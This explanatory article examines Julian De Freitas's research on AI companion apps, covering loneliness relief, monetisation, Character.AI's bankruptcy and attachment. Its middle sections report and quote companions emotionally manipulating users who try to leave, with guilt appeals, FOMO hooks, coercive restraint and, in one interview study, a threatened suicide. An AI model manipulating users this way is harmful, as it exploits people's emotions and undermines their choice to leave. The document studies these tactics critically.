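# Julian De Freitas on manipulative design in AI companions

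## What is De Freitas's argument, and why does it start with how companion apps make money?

Julian De Freitas is a psychologist at Harvard Business School who studies how consumers perceive, adopt and use AI systems. Much of his recent work is about AI companions, the chatbot apps that firms sell as friends or romantic partners. He has a bachelor's degree from Yale, a master's from Oxford and a doctorate in psychology from Harvard, according to ScholarLink's *Dr. Julian De Freitas*. Karpas (2026) identifies him as currently an associate professor of marketing and director of the school's Ethical Intelligence Lab in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, a podcast report that includes an interview with him.

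An AI companion is a chatbot that a firm designs and markets for an ongoing emotional relationship. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) write that a companion, unlike an AI assistant, is empathetic rather than neutral, has no task to complete, and is meant for a lasting relationship. Siri is an assistant, while Replika, which its maker advertises as "the AI companion who cares", and Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters, are companions. The same language model can power either kind, so the difference lies in the instructions a firm gives the model and how it presents the product.

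De Freitas thinks these apps can do good. He told Karpas that chatbots could, in theory, offer "all those positive benefits without also the negatives". On that view the technology alone does not account for the harm, and he looks for the cause in what earns firms money. Set out in order, his argument runs like this:

1. Companions can help people. This is evidence: in his experiments, people felt less lonely after fifteen minutes with one.
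2. Firms earn more when users stay longer or keep their subscriptions. This is an inference from how the apps charge. De Freitas has not measured what an extra minute of conversation brings in.
3. The emotional bond gives firms a means of holding users. There is evidence that many companion apps answer a goodbye with emotional pressure and that such messages keep people talking. That firms intend this is an inference.
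4. Some of these means escape users' notice. This too is evidence, from experiments in which people were poor at recognising manipulation that worked on their curiosity.
5. Competition alone will therefore not remove them, because a user cannot leave an app over a tactic that he or she has not noticed. This is an inference, and the case for regulation leans on it heavily.

His own wording of the last point is more tentative. He told Karpas that consumers who detect manipulation "might eventually turn from the app", and that regulators might "perhaps" want to say which imperceptible tactics are acceptable.

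Designers call this kind of practice a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers users towards what the firm wants at the expense of their own choice or interest. Familiar examples include an opt-out button that reads "No, I like paying full price" and an account that users can delete only from a desktop browser. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) extends the idea from buttons and menus to conversation.

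### The loneliness experiments

The research began with a business-school case that De Freitas was writing about Replika in 2022. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the company's investors told him that one of the app's main attractions was that it made users less lonely. He built his own friendly chatbot, talked to it for fifteen minutes a day and found that it made him feel better. He and three co-authors then set out to test the investors' claim.

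De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, first looked at how people already used such apps. Loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Of about 3,200 real conversations on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, roughly 5% explicitly mentioned loneliness, and these lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 for the rest. The difference in length matters to the commercial argument as much as to the psychological one, because if lonely people talk for nearly twice as long, a firm that earns from conversation earns most from them.

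The main experiment measured people's loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after each person spent fifteen minutes on one activity. The last column gives the effect size as Cohen's d, which is the change in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small.

| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
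| Chatting with the same bot, believing it human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 (lonelier) |

The researchers concluded from these figures that a companion eases loneliness "on par only with interacting with another person". But that other person was a stranger from the same pool of paid online participants, who chatted by text for 15 minutes. With groups of around fifty, failing to find a difference between the two effects also doesn't establish that they are equal. The researchers dropped 305 of their 601 recruits for misreading a question about the survey itself, though they report that the results hold when those people are included.

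A longer experiment tested whether the relief lasts. For a week, 314 people chatted with a companion for fifteen minutes a day, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 points over each day's conversation (d = 0.20), and after chatting people were significantly less lonely than the comparison group on four of the seven days. But loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and no faster among those who chatted, so there was no sign that the daily reductions added up. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026), describes the reductions as "momentary".

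To find out why companion chatbots reduce loneliness, De Freitas and his co-authors ran three chatbots on GPT-4 and varied mainly the instructions. Among 1,381 people, the caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and a competent but unemotional assistant by 2.1, while a bot limited to grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. People rated how far they felt heard at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the assistant, and this rating accounted for more of the drop in loneliness than their rating of the bot's competence did. People gave both ratings after the chat, along with their loneliness, so it is not fully clear which caused which. A further experiment with 713 people measured loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had primed people in the first experiment. The companion group was 11 points less lonely than users of the restricted bot,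 an effect size of 0.40. De Freitas also reported at a seminar, summarised in Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), that chatting helped more than journaling, so the benefit apparently doesn't come only from putting one's troubles into words.

Newer research suggests that the relief doesn't last. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned students to one of three activities on the chat service Discord, including texting a fellow first-year student and chatting with a bot the team had designed as an ideal supportive friend. Only texting between people reduced loneliness over time, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The two sets of results are compatible, because a conversation may lift someone's mood for the evening without reducing the underlying loneliness. But the newer results limit the benefit that De Freitas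 can claim. Relief that fades by the next day also gives the user a reason to come back, which benefits the company whether or not it helps the user.

Karpas reports that this finding turned De Freitas's attention to the harms. A few lines of instruction had made a chatbot warm enough to comfort people, and a firm could write instructions with other aims. At the seminar, he listed risks including manipulation, users' dependence on the firm's updates, the bots' tendency to agree with people, and the particular vulnerability of children.

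### How Replika charges for a relationship

The research began with a teaching case about revenue, "Replika AI: Monetizing a Chatbot", which De Freitas wrote with Nicole Tempest Keller in 2022. The case puts students in the position of Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's co-founder and chief executive. According to Harvard Business School's *Publications* page, it is set in early 2018, when the app is a year old and Kuyda must decide how to make money from it.

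Replika settled on a "freemium" model, with free basic conversation and a charge for everything else. In the May 2025 version of their study of the app, De Freitas and colleagues report that a subscription cost $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Users could also make separate in-app purchases to change the companion's looks, personality and knowledge. Subscribers could have voice calls and choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. The description of the spouse option invited them to "exchange vows and roleplay married life". Citing the teaching case, the researchers say about half of users were in a romantic relationship with their Replika. Users who wanted a closer relationship with the companion therefore had to pay for it.

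Companion apps have three sources of income, and De Freitas and colleagues argue that all of them benefit from longer engagement. Advertising benefits most directly, since a longer session has room for more advertisements. In-app purchases benefit less directly, because someone who spends hours with a character has more chances to buy it something, and arguably more reason to.

Subscription revenue depends on churn, the loss of users who stop using or paying for a product. To use invented rates, if 10% of subscribers left every month, the average subscriber would stay ten months and, at $19.99 a month, bring in about $200 before costs. Halving churn to 5% would double both the average stay and the revenue, to about $400. De Freitas and colleagues note that many companion apps combine very long sessions with high churn over the long run. The incentive to keep users is weaker for those who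 buy a lifetime subscription, which costs as much as fifteen monthly payments, because the firm earns no further fee from their later conversations.

One objection is that a business that depends on renewals has good reason to keep its customers content, and a message that keeps someone on the app ten minutes longer tonight may lose it a subscriber next month. De Freitas's own data support this objection. In the last experiment of the manipulation paper, people who received manipulative farewell messages reported a stronger intention to quit the app and to speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. The experiment measured stated intentions rather than cancellations, but the results suggest that clumsy manipulation hurts the business.

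His reply depends on tactics that people do not recognise. If users punish only what they notice, firms trying to please them will drop the guilt-tripping messages and keep the subtle ones. That seems right, but it makes the argument narrower than a general charge that engagement corrupts these firms. Firms might also keep the subtle messages because of what they can measure. A firm can see at once that a message lengthened a session, but it cannot easily trace a cancellation weeks later to any one goodbye. This is plausible, but confirming it would require the companies' internal data.

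### What Character.AI's bankruptcy adds

On 12 October 2026, Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a firm keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The filings made a large companion app's accounts public. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, took the main figures from the chief executive's sworn declaration. The app had about 12 million monthly users, who averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $5.3 million, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, and it was losing $8–9 million a month. Rijo cautions that it is unclear from the declaration whether the two-hour average dates from before or after the company barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

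This engagement was extraordinarily high, but it was not profitable. The company spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the news site 404 Media. That is about $7 million a month, more than the app's income in its best month. For each monthly user, the company spent roughly 58 cents on computing and earned 44 cents in revenue. These costs rise with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out. A social network can serve one more minute of scrolling for almost nothing, but a companion app pays to generate each reply. De Freitas's premise therefore needs a qualification. Longer use raises revenue, but it raises profit only when the extra revenue exceeds the extra cost.

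The company's response fits his account better. It moved to cheaper models, launched advertising in mid-2025 and added in-app purchases in early 2026. Within thirteen months advertising had grown fivefold and supplied nearly half of its income. Under financial strain, Character.AI turned to the kind of revenue that depends most closely on time spent in the app. None of the published figures links that change to how its characters handle goodbyes, so they illustrate the incentive but don't show that anyone acted on it in the way De Freitas fears.

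Character.ai's collapse was not a case of customers punishing manipulation either. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company admitted the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal trouble. The lawsuits alleged that chatbots had pushed children towards suicide and self-harm, a different and more serious complaint than that a chatbot pressed users to stay when they said goodbye. Still, the lawsuits show that legal liability can strain a companion firm's finances in a way that, on this evidence, user dissatisfaction did not.

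The app will probably survive. On 2 December, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for its consumer platform, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash and covers 21 million user accounts, and state regulators are resisting the sale ahead of a court hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. If the court approves the sale, the new owner will have paid a little over a dollar in cash per account for a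 service that costs more to run than it earns. The owner will then have to earn more from each hour of conversation or spend less on providing it.

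## What do companion apps say when a user tries to leave, and does it work?

De Freitas and colleagues found that people often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, as they would to a friend. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and on some apps the share passed half, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). De Freitas told the newspaper that a goodbye gives the app "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave". Most software gets no such signal, because people simply close the window. A firm that earns more from longer conversations has the most to gain from stepping in just as one is about to end.

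### Six ways of answering a goodbye

To find out how apps respond to that signal, the researchers audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Chai, Character.AI, Replika and the wellness app Flourish. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user and exchanged four casual messages with the companion. The researchers then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They did this 200 times on each of the six apps, using a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that nothing carried over. The abstract of the 2025 paper calls these "1,200 real farewells", although the researchers supplied the goodbyes and only the companions' replies were real.

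Two of the authors then read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages. They add up to more than the 374 manipulative replies because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect (leaving hurts the companion) | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 79 |
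| Emotional pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| FOMO hook (fear of missing out) | Offering to show the user a new selfie | 58 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Grabbing the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if the user had not said it | 12 |

PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies to goodbyes (59%), followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.AI (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). Flourish had none. The paper's headline figure of 37.4% covers the 1,000 replies from the other five apps. Including Flourish lowers it to 31%. The paper's closing discussion puts the share at "nearly half", which neither figure supports. These rates apply only when a user says goodbye. If they held for ordinary users, and 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations included a farewell, roughly 4% to 9% of all conversations would include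 one of these messages. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures come from different conversations.

How alarming the audit looks also depends on what counts as manipulation. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without being manipulative, yet the line falls in the largest category, premature exit. Excluding both that category and pressure to respond would still leave 172 to 199 replies, or 17% to 20% of those from the five apps. The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they were authors with a hypothesis to test, and their agreement doesn't show that an outsider would have judged the same replies manipulative.

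### The app that let people go

The researchers had predicted that Flourish would not manipulate users, and they take its lack of manipulation as a sign that manipulative design is not inevitable. One app is enough to show that. It is much weaker evidence for their further suggestion that a firm's purpose, wellness or retention, shapes how its chatbot responds when users try to leave, because Flourish is a different sort of product. Its chatbot recommends journaling, nature walks and conversations with other people, according to Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, a trial of the app with 486 American students. Flourish does use features such as badges and streaks to bring people back. Students in the trial used it on about three and a half days a week when they had been asked to use it on two, so an app can apparently keep people interested without pressuring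 them to stay when they try to leave.

De Freitas has a stake in this comparison. He is an author of the trial, and its disclosures state that he advises the company behind Flourish and holds shares in it. They don't give a start date, so the tie may be more recent than the audit. Where the manipulation paper introduces Flourish, it describes it as a public benefit corporation and doesn't mention the connection. Generous coding is unlikely to explain a score of zero out of 200, but outside coders would have been most useful for this app.

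### What happened after the goodbye

The audit could not show whether such messages work, because a language model played the user. So on 24 May 2025 the researchers had 1,161 paid participants recruited online chat for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then said the required time was over and asked each person to pick one of three goodbyes. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell ("Goodbye and take care") or a message using one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The experiment did not test the sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, so it does not support the Harvard Gazette's report that all six tactics kept people longer.

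The table's last column comes from a later experiment, in which other people read the same manipulative messages and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| FOMO hook | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
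| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the plain goodbye did, and the FOMO hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept them much longer. The widely repeated claim that manipulation produces "14 times more" engagement comes from this result and refers to the number of messages sent. People who got the hook sent nearly 16 times as many messages as people who got the plain goodbye, but the researchers count only the increase, which is a little over 14 times the plain-goodbye average. The multiple is so large because that average was only 0.23 messages, which means at least three in four people sent no further message after a plain goodbye. In absolute terms, the hook gained about 82 seconds and three or four short messages.

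The choice of control may also explain part of the gap. "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, but when a companion announces that it has one more thing to say, the user has to reply to hear it. A control message with an innocent question would have separated ordinary turn-taking from emotional pressure. Turn-taking alone would probably explain only one message, though, and people sent more than three.

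### Curiosity, anger and good manners

To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked everyone how curious, angry, guilty or entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel, and tested which of these feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. After the FOMO hook, curiosity accounted for extra time, messages and words. Anger accounted for extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not for extra time, which fits a quick retort better than a renewed conversation. The researchers interpret this anger as reactance, the anger and resistance people feel when they think their freedom to choose is threatened. Guilt did not account for any of the extra engagement, but that may only be because people had known Jessie so briefly. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* recounts De Freitas's later argument that companions hold users partly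 by appearing to need care.

The evidence for these explanations is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, because only the messages were randomly assigned, not people's feelings about them. People also rated their feelings only after the conversation had ended.

The transcripts show how people replied, which the ratings did not capture. Among 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once, 42.8% of people answered politely and 14.8% pushed back. Three quarters wrote back to repeat that they were leaving. When Jessie told one person that they were not going anywhere, the person offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". Another answered the guilt appeal with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". After the FOMO hook, everyone in the sample asked in some form what the one more thing was.

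Enjoyment did not account for any of the extra engagement. This matters a lot to De Freitas, because the messages would be hard to call manipulative if people had stayed for pleasure. A follow-up with 1,160 people in June 2025 compared only the FOMO hook with the plain goodbye and had the same result. The hook raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale, but people liked the prospect of continuing about as much as the control group did, at around 57. Making people curious isn't obviously harmful, so the case for calling the hook manipulative rests on people having stayed longer than they meant to.

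The experiment can't show that Jessie's reply overrode a wish to leave that people had formed themselves, because a pop-up told participants to say goodbye in words the researchers had written. The setting may also have made participants less likely to stay, since paid participants have other tasks to do and these ones did not know that staying longer would earn them a small bonus. A real user late at night might be easier to keep, or much harder if they had heard the same line the night before.

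The June experiment also varied how long people had talked beforehand, and whether it was five minutes or fifteen made no difference to how well the hook worked. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that "No one should feel like they're immune to this". An average effect can't establish that no one is immune, but the result suggests that a curiosity hook can work without an existing relationship. The experiment is weak evidence about guilt, because both groups were talking to a companion they had just met, and the researchers acknowledge that months of intimacy could make appeals to obligation stronger.

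### Which tactics would a firm keep?

The backlash against coercive and needy goodbyes appeared in the last experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange with a companion from an invented company, Companiona, and judged the company. Restraint and emotional neglect put people off the app and made them more willing to hold the company liable. Support for suing it rose from 17 points to 37 for restraint and 31 for emotional neglect. Pressure to respond made people more willing to quit and to complain. Premature exit only made them more likely to see the company as liable, and the FOMO hook had none of these effects.

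De Freitas expects firms to keep the subtle tactics because of both this result and the earlier one, since the tactic that kept people longest also did the firm no measurable harm. He told Karpas that the most effective tactics are "the ones that I don't even know I'm sort of being subject to". According to the Harvard Gazette, he advised firms to reconsider these tactics or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". A firm could follow the second part of that advice by keeping only the subtle tactics, which is the outcome he fears.

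De Freitas told Karpas that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when it takes the form of FOMO. His own last experiment fits this poorly, because participants rated all five messages, including the FOMO hook, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral one. They recognized the manipulation when asked, but did not hold it against the company. Answering a direct question about manipulation is easier than spotting it in the middle of a chat, however, and De Freitas and colleagues report in a 2026 abstract that perceived manipulative intent suppresses engagement driven by curiosity. Together, these findings support a more modest claim than the one he made to Karpas, namely that people tend not to object to a FOMO hook, and that those who see through it are harder to keep engaged.

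Even the finding that hooks don't hurt the firm is less solid than it looks. For this experiment, the researchers replaced Jessie's warm goodbye with a flatter control, "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made a companion with one more thing to say seem friendly by comparison. A warmer control might have shown a penalty. Participants also judged a single exchange on paper, and the same hook every evening for a month might annoy them more. De Freitas may well be right that the market will leave subtle tactics in place, but so far his evidence covers only people's first encounter with them.

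### Did anyone design this?

The manipulation paper leaves open whether the messages come from developers' instructions, from training a model to maximise engagement, or from unplanned effects of training. The audit gives some reason to doubt a finely tuned strategy. FOMO hooks, the most effective tactic with the least backlash, appeared in only 58 replies, while emotional neglect and restraint, the two tactics that most annoyed people, appeared 129 times in total. A firm that had tested its farewell messages would be unlikely to end up with that mix. The rates also don't closely match the apps' sources of income. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising at the time, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial companions. On services with user-made characters, some of the possessiveness may come from whoever wrote the character, and a companion that grabs the user's arm may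 be following its role in a dramatic story.

The firms are still responsible, because they can read their own companions' replies and choose whether to change them. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, use a definition of dark patterns that depends on who gains and who loses, regardless of the designer's intention. They examined the interfaces of five popular companion apps, including Replika, and found dark patterns in all five. They did not study farewell messages, but they did record that one of the apps, HiWaifu, shows a pop-up suggesting similar characters to talk to whenever a user closes a chat. Someone had to build that pop-up, whereas a language model might produce a clingy goodbye by accident.

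The best evidence that such behaviour reaches people in long relationships comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026). The researchers interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and most shared parts of their chat histories. The companions coaxed them into further conversation and claimed to need their care, much as in the audit. The study can't show how common this is, because it had few participants and the researchers approached some of them because they had already posted about their experiences. It also doesn't replicate the experiments. But it records behaviour that a fifteen-minute chat with Jessie could not, including a companion threatening suicide when its user suggested ending the relationship.

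## Why does it matter that the product seems to care?

A guilt appeal such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" can only work on a user who feels some responsibility for the companion. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, offers an explanation for that feeling. The paper applies attachment theory to findings from his own and other people's studies, and reports no new experiment. Psychologists first developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. It holds that stress triggers an innate drive to seek out an attachment figure, someone or something a person turns to for comfort and security, and whose loss causes distress.

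### Four signs of attachment

Psychologists recognise an attachment by four markers, and De Freitas finds some evidence for each of them among people who use AI companions.

| Marker | Meaning | Evidence he cites |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity maintenance | Wanting to stay close to the attachment figure | Fourteen Replika users told interviewers that they talked to it daily, and some kept it open while they worked |
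| Separation distress | Sadness and longing when the figure is gone | Users' reactions to app updates |
| Safe haven | Turning to the figure for comfort when upset | Short-term relief from loneliness; 12% of 1,060 American teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support |
| Secure base | Feeling safe enough to explore and act independently | Students who used the wellness app Flourish felt more connected to their university |

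De Freitas concedes that the evidence is most tentative for the secure base. Flourish's chatbot encourages people to talk to other people, so the students may have benefited from that advice rather than from any attachment to the bot. In another experiment he cites, 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games for 21 days, and chatting had no overall effect on their social health. This gap matters because the secure base is the marker that would make an attachment good for someone's wider life. The evidence for the four markers also comes from different groups of users, so it isn't clear that the same people show all four.

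The most striking evidence of closeness comes from a survey of 101 Replika users, whom De Freitas and colleagues recruited from Reddit forums about the app. Users rated how satisfied they were with each of eight relationships, including those with a stranger, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member and a favourite brand, and how far they could count on each when things went wrong. They also showed how close they felt by picking one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. On all three measures, Replika ranked above every other relationship except the one with a close family member.

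The survey had no separate category for a human partner, and its respondents were unusual. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which the researchers take as a hint that they were more reclusive than most people. More than a third regarded Replika as their partner. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships.

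De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they combine qualities that people usually find separately. A treasured object is always available but cannot respond. A celebrity has an inner life but doesn't know that the fan exists. Pets respond and never criticise, but they can't talk through their owner's bad day. Friends can, but they are sometimes busy or disapproving. He describes a companion as responsive, empathetic, available, seemingly sentient, validating, non-judgemental and able to draw out care. The comparison describes typical cases, and he has not measured whether attachment grows as these qualities accumulate. His own data suggest that it isn't so simple, since Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their companion, although he credits pets with fewer of the seven qualities.

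### A product that seems to need looking after

Attachment theory also describes a caregiving drive, which moves people to protect and comfort someone who appears distressed. A companion can appeal to this drive in a particular user in every conversation, whereas an object cannot appeal to it at all and a celebrity cannot direct an appeal at one particular fan. De Freitas calls the result "caregiving-system capture". A user who closes the app gives up a source of comfort and abandons something that appears to need them, a combination he calls a "double whammy". He suspects that adolescents are especially susceptible, along with older people who have lost the relatives or pets they used to look after.

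None of this requires the user to believe that the companion is alive. If people respond to signs of distress, a sentence can be such a sign whatever produced it, much as audiences cry over characters they know are invented. Chen and Hiniker's interviews include several examples. One man in a relationship with ChatGPT said, "She actually knows that she's virtual and I also know it myself", yet he was deeply moved when she said she wished she could cook for him. A woman suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform nudging her to chat, but still thought the companion might need company more than she did. When another man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking it what was wrong. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and winning him back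 cost her money because it used up her free messages.

De Freitas's farewell experiment supports the theory less than these stories do, because the reply that appealed most directly to the urge to care held people for the shortest time of the five manipulative replies. If caregiving capture matters, it probably matters in relationships that have lasted much longer than fifteen minutes.

De Freitas suggests that researchers strengthen people's attachment to a companion, for instance through personalisation or repeated conversations, and then test whether appeals for care keep them engaged longer. He also predicts that feeling responsible for a companion helps to explain why some users withdraw from other people, beyond the effect of the comfort it gives them. He reports no test of either idea. An independent framework, *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), had already listed "propensity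 to engender protectiveness" among the traits that could harm users, but it too is openly speculative.

### What happened when the companions changed

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic roleplay, a feature for subscribers, worldwide. Companions that had reciprocated now answered "let's change the subject". Users wrote that they felt rejected and heartbroken, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

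OpenAI's launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 offered a comparison. The company had announced the change in advance, but many users missed the older model's warmth. De Freitas and his co-authors analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the thirty days before and after the two updates and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour*. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) gives the main figures.

| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
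|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

The last row covers only posts that already expressed a loss, so it does not mean that a fifth of Replika's users had a mental health problem.

After an update, people wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". De Freitas calls this sense identity discontinuity. The idea draws on earlier experiments in which people relied more on moral character and personality than on memory to judge whether someone was still the same person. A companion can therefore keep its name, face and record of past conversations and still seem like a stranger.

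Customers also complain when a firm changes a product they like, so the researchers tried to separate grief from ordinary disappointment. With the help of Replika's chief executive, they recruited 120 users from the company's official forums and asked them to imagine losing Replika and six other things. Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika (roughly 75 points out of 100 for each). But they expected to mourn Replika (64 points) more than any of the other things except a pet (75). A favourite brand scored 47 for mourning. These are predictions by committed users, and people are not always good at predicting grief.

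Reddit posts record real reactions, but De Freitas told Boles that the study captured only language, not clinical assessments, and that Reddit users are self-selecting and more likely to be heavy users. In the earlier version of the Replika analysis, the forums went from about 93 posts a day to about 374 after the update, so some of the rise in negativity may have come from people who turned up to complain. In that version, about 25% of posts before the update were negative, rather than 13%, which makes the jump about half as large. The link with the update itself is more secure, because negative posts did not become more common in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

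Replika changed its chatbot in response to a regulator, and GPT-5 was reportedly less inclined to flatter its users, which many critics of companion apps would welcome. Neither company made its change to keep people talking. Attachment can therefore expose people to harm even when a firm is trying to make its product safer. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) expect new protections for vulnerable users to cause more of these endings, and write that no platform has deliberately designed for such endings.

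### Grief without an ending, and staying despite harm

In *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (2025), De Freitas and the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen name two risks that follow from strong attachments: ambiguous loss and dysfunctional dependence.

Ambiguous loss is grief without a clear ending. Families of people with dementia often experience it, because their relative is alive but no longer seems to be the same person. Users of an altered AI companion are in a similar position. The companion still answers to the same name, and they can reasonably hope that the next update will bring the old one back, as eventually happened at Replika. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a clinical paper from 2026, suggests that distress after the sudden withdrawal of an AI support service may be an expected response, and may also be a consumer protection issue.

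Dysfunctional dependence means that people keep using a companion even when the interactions harm them. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?* (2025), De Freitas compared this to an abusive relationship, in which users might even put the companion's needs above their own. He distinguished this from attachment, which he said "per se, is not problematic" and can bring real benefits, including a sense of security that makes people more resilient. According to attachment theory, people become anxious and seek more reassurance when the figure they depend on is unreliable. On his account, then, companions do harm when they change without warning, respond badly in a crisis or exploit the user's concern for them.

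The distinction is hard to apply in practice. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a 2026 study, measures emotional dependence by whether people say they rely on AI to calm down, feel unsettled when it is unavailable, find it hard to limit their conversations and struggle to manage their emotions without it. Agreeing with the first two statements could equally reflect ordinary attachment. None of the four covers whether people keep using AI despite being harmed, which is what De Freitas means by dysfunctional.

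An unreliable companion could do the most damage in a crisis, because people who treat a chatbot as a safe haven may tell it things they tell nobody else. In *Chatbots and Mental Health*, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues found mental health crises in a minority of real conversations on two companion apps. They then tested several commercial companions, which often failed to recognise signs of distress or respond to them appropriately. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that at least one app offered help when a message contained the word "suicide" but was not prepared for "I want to cut myself".

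A 2026 review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reports that chatbots have become much better since those tests at responding to explicit statements such as "I want to end it", though other tests with simulated teenagers still found dangerous replies. Companion firms seem less prepared than the makers of general assistants. Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, found that seven of fifteen companion services had a content policy on self-harm, compared with all ten general assistants. Having a policy doesn't guarantee a good reply, but not having one is worrying when a product invites people to confide in it.

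De Freitas also cites evidence of benefit. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the app. But it suggests that a companion that simply refused to discuss suicide could fail some of the people it now helps.

### How much is design, and how much is who chooses these apps?

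The closeness survey and the Reddit analysis cannot show whether companions create strong attachments or attract people already inclined to form them. De Freitas told Boles that he does not know how much depends on individual differences, such as having fewer friends offline, but he suspects that both those differences and the apps' design contribute.

The best evidence on design comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, because they randomly assigned 3,534 British adults to chatbots instead of letting them choose. The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to produce five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. Of the participants, 2,028 talked to their chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks,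 and the rest talked to it once.

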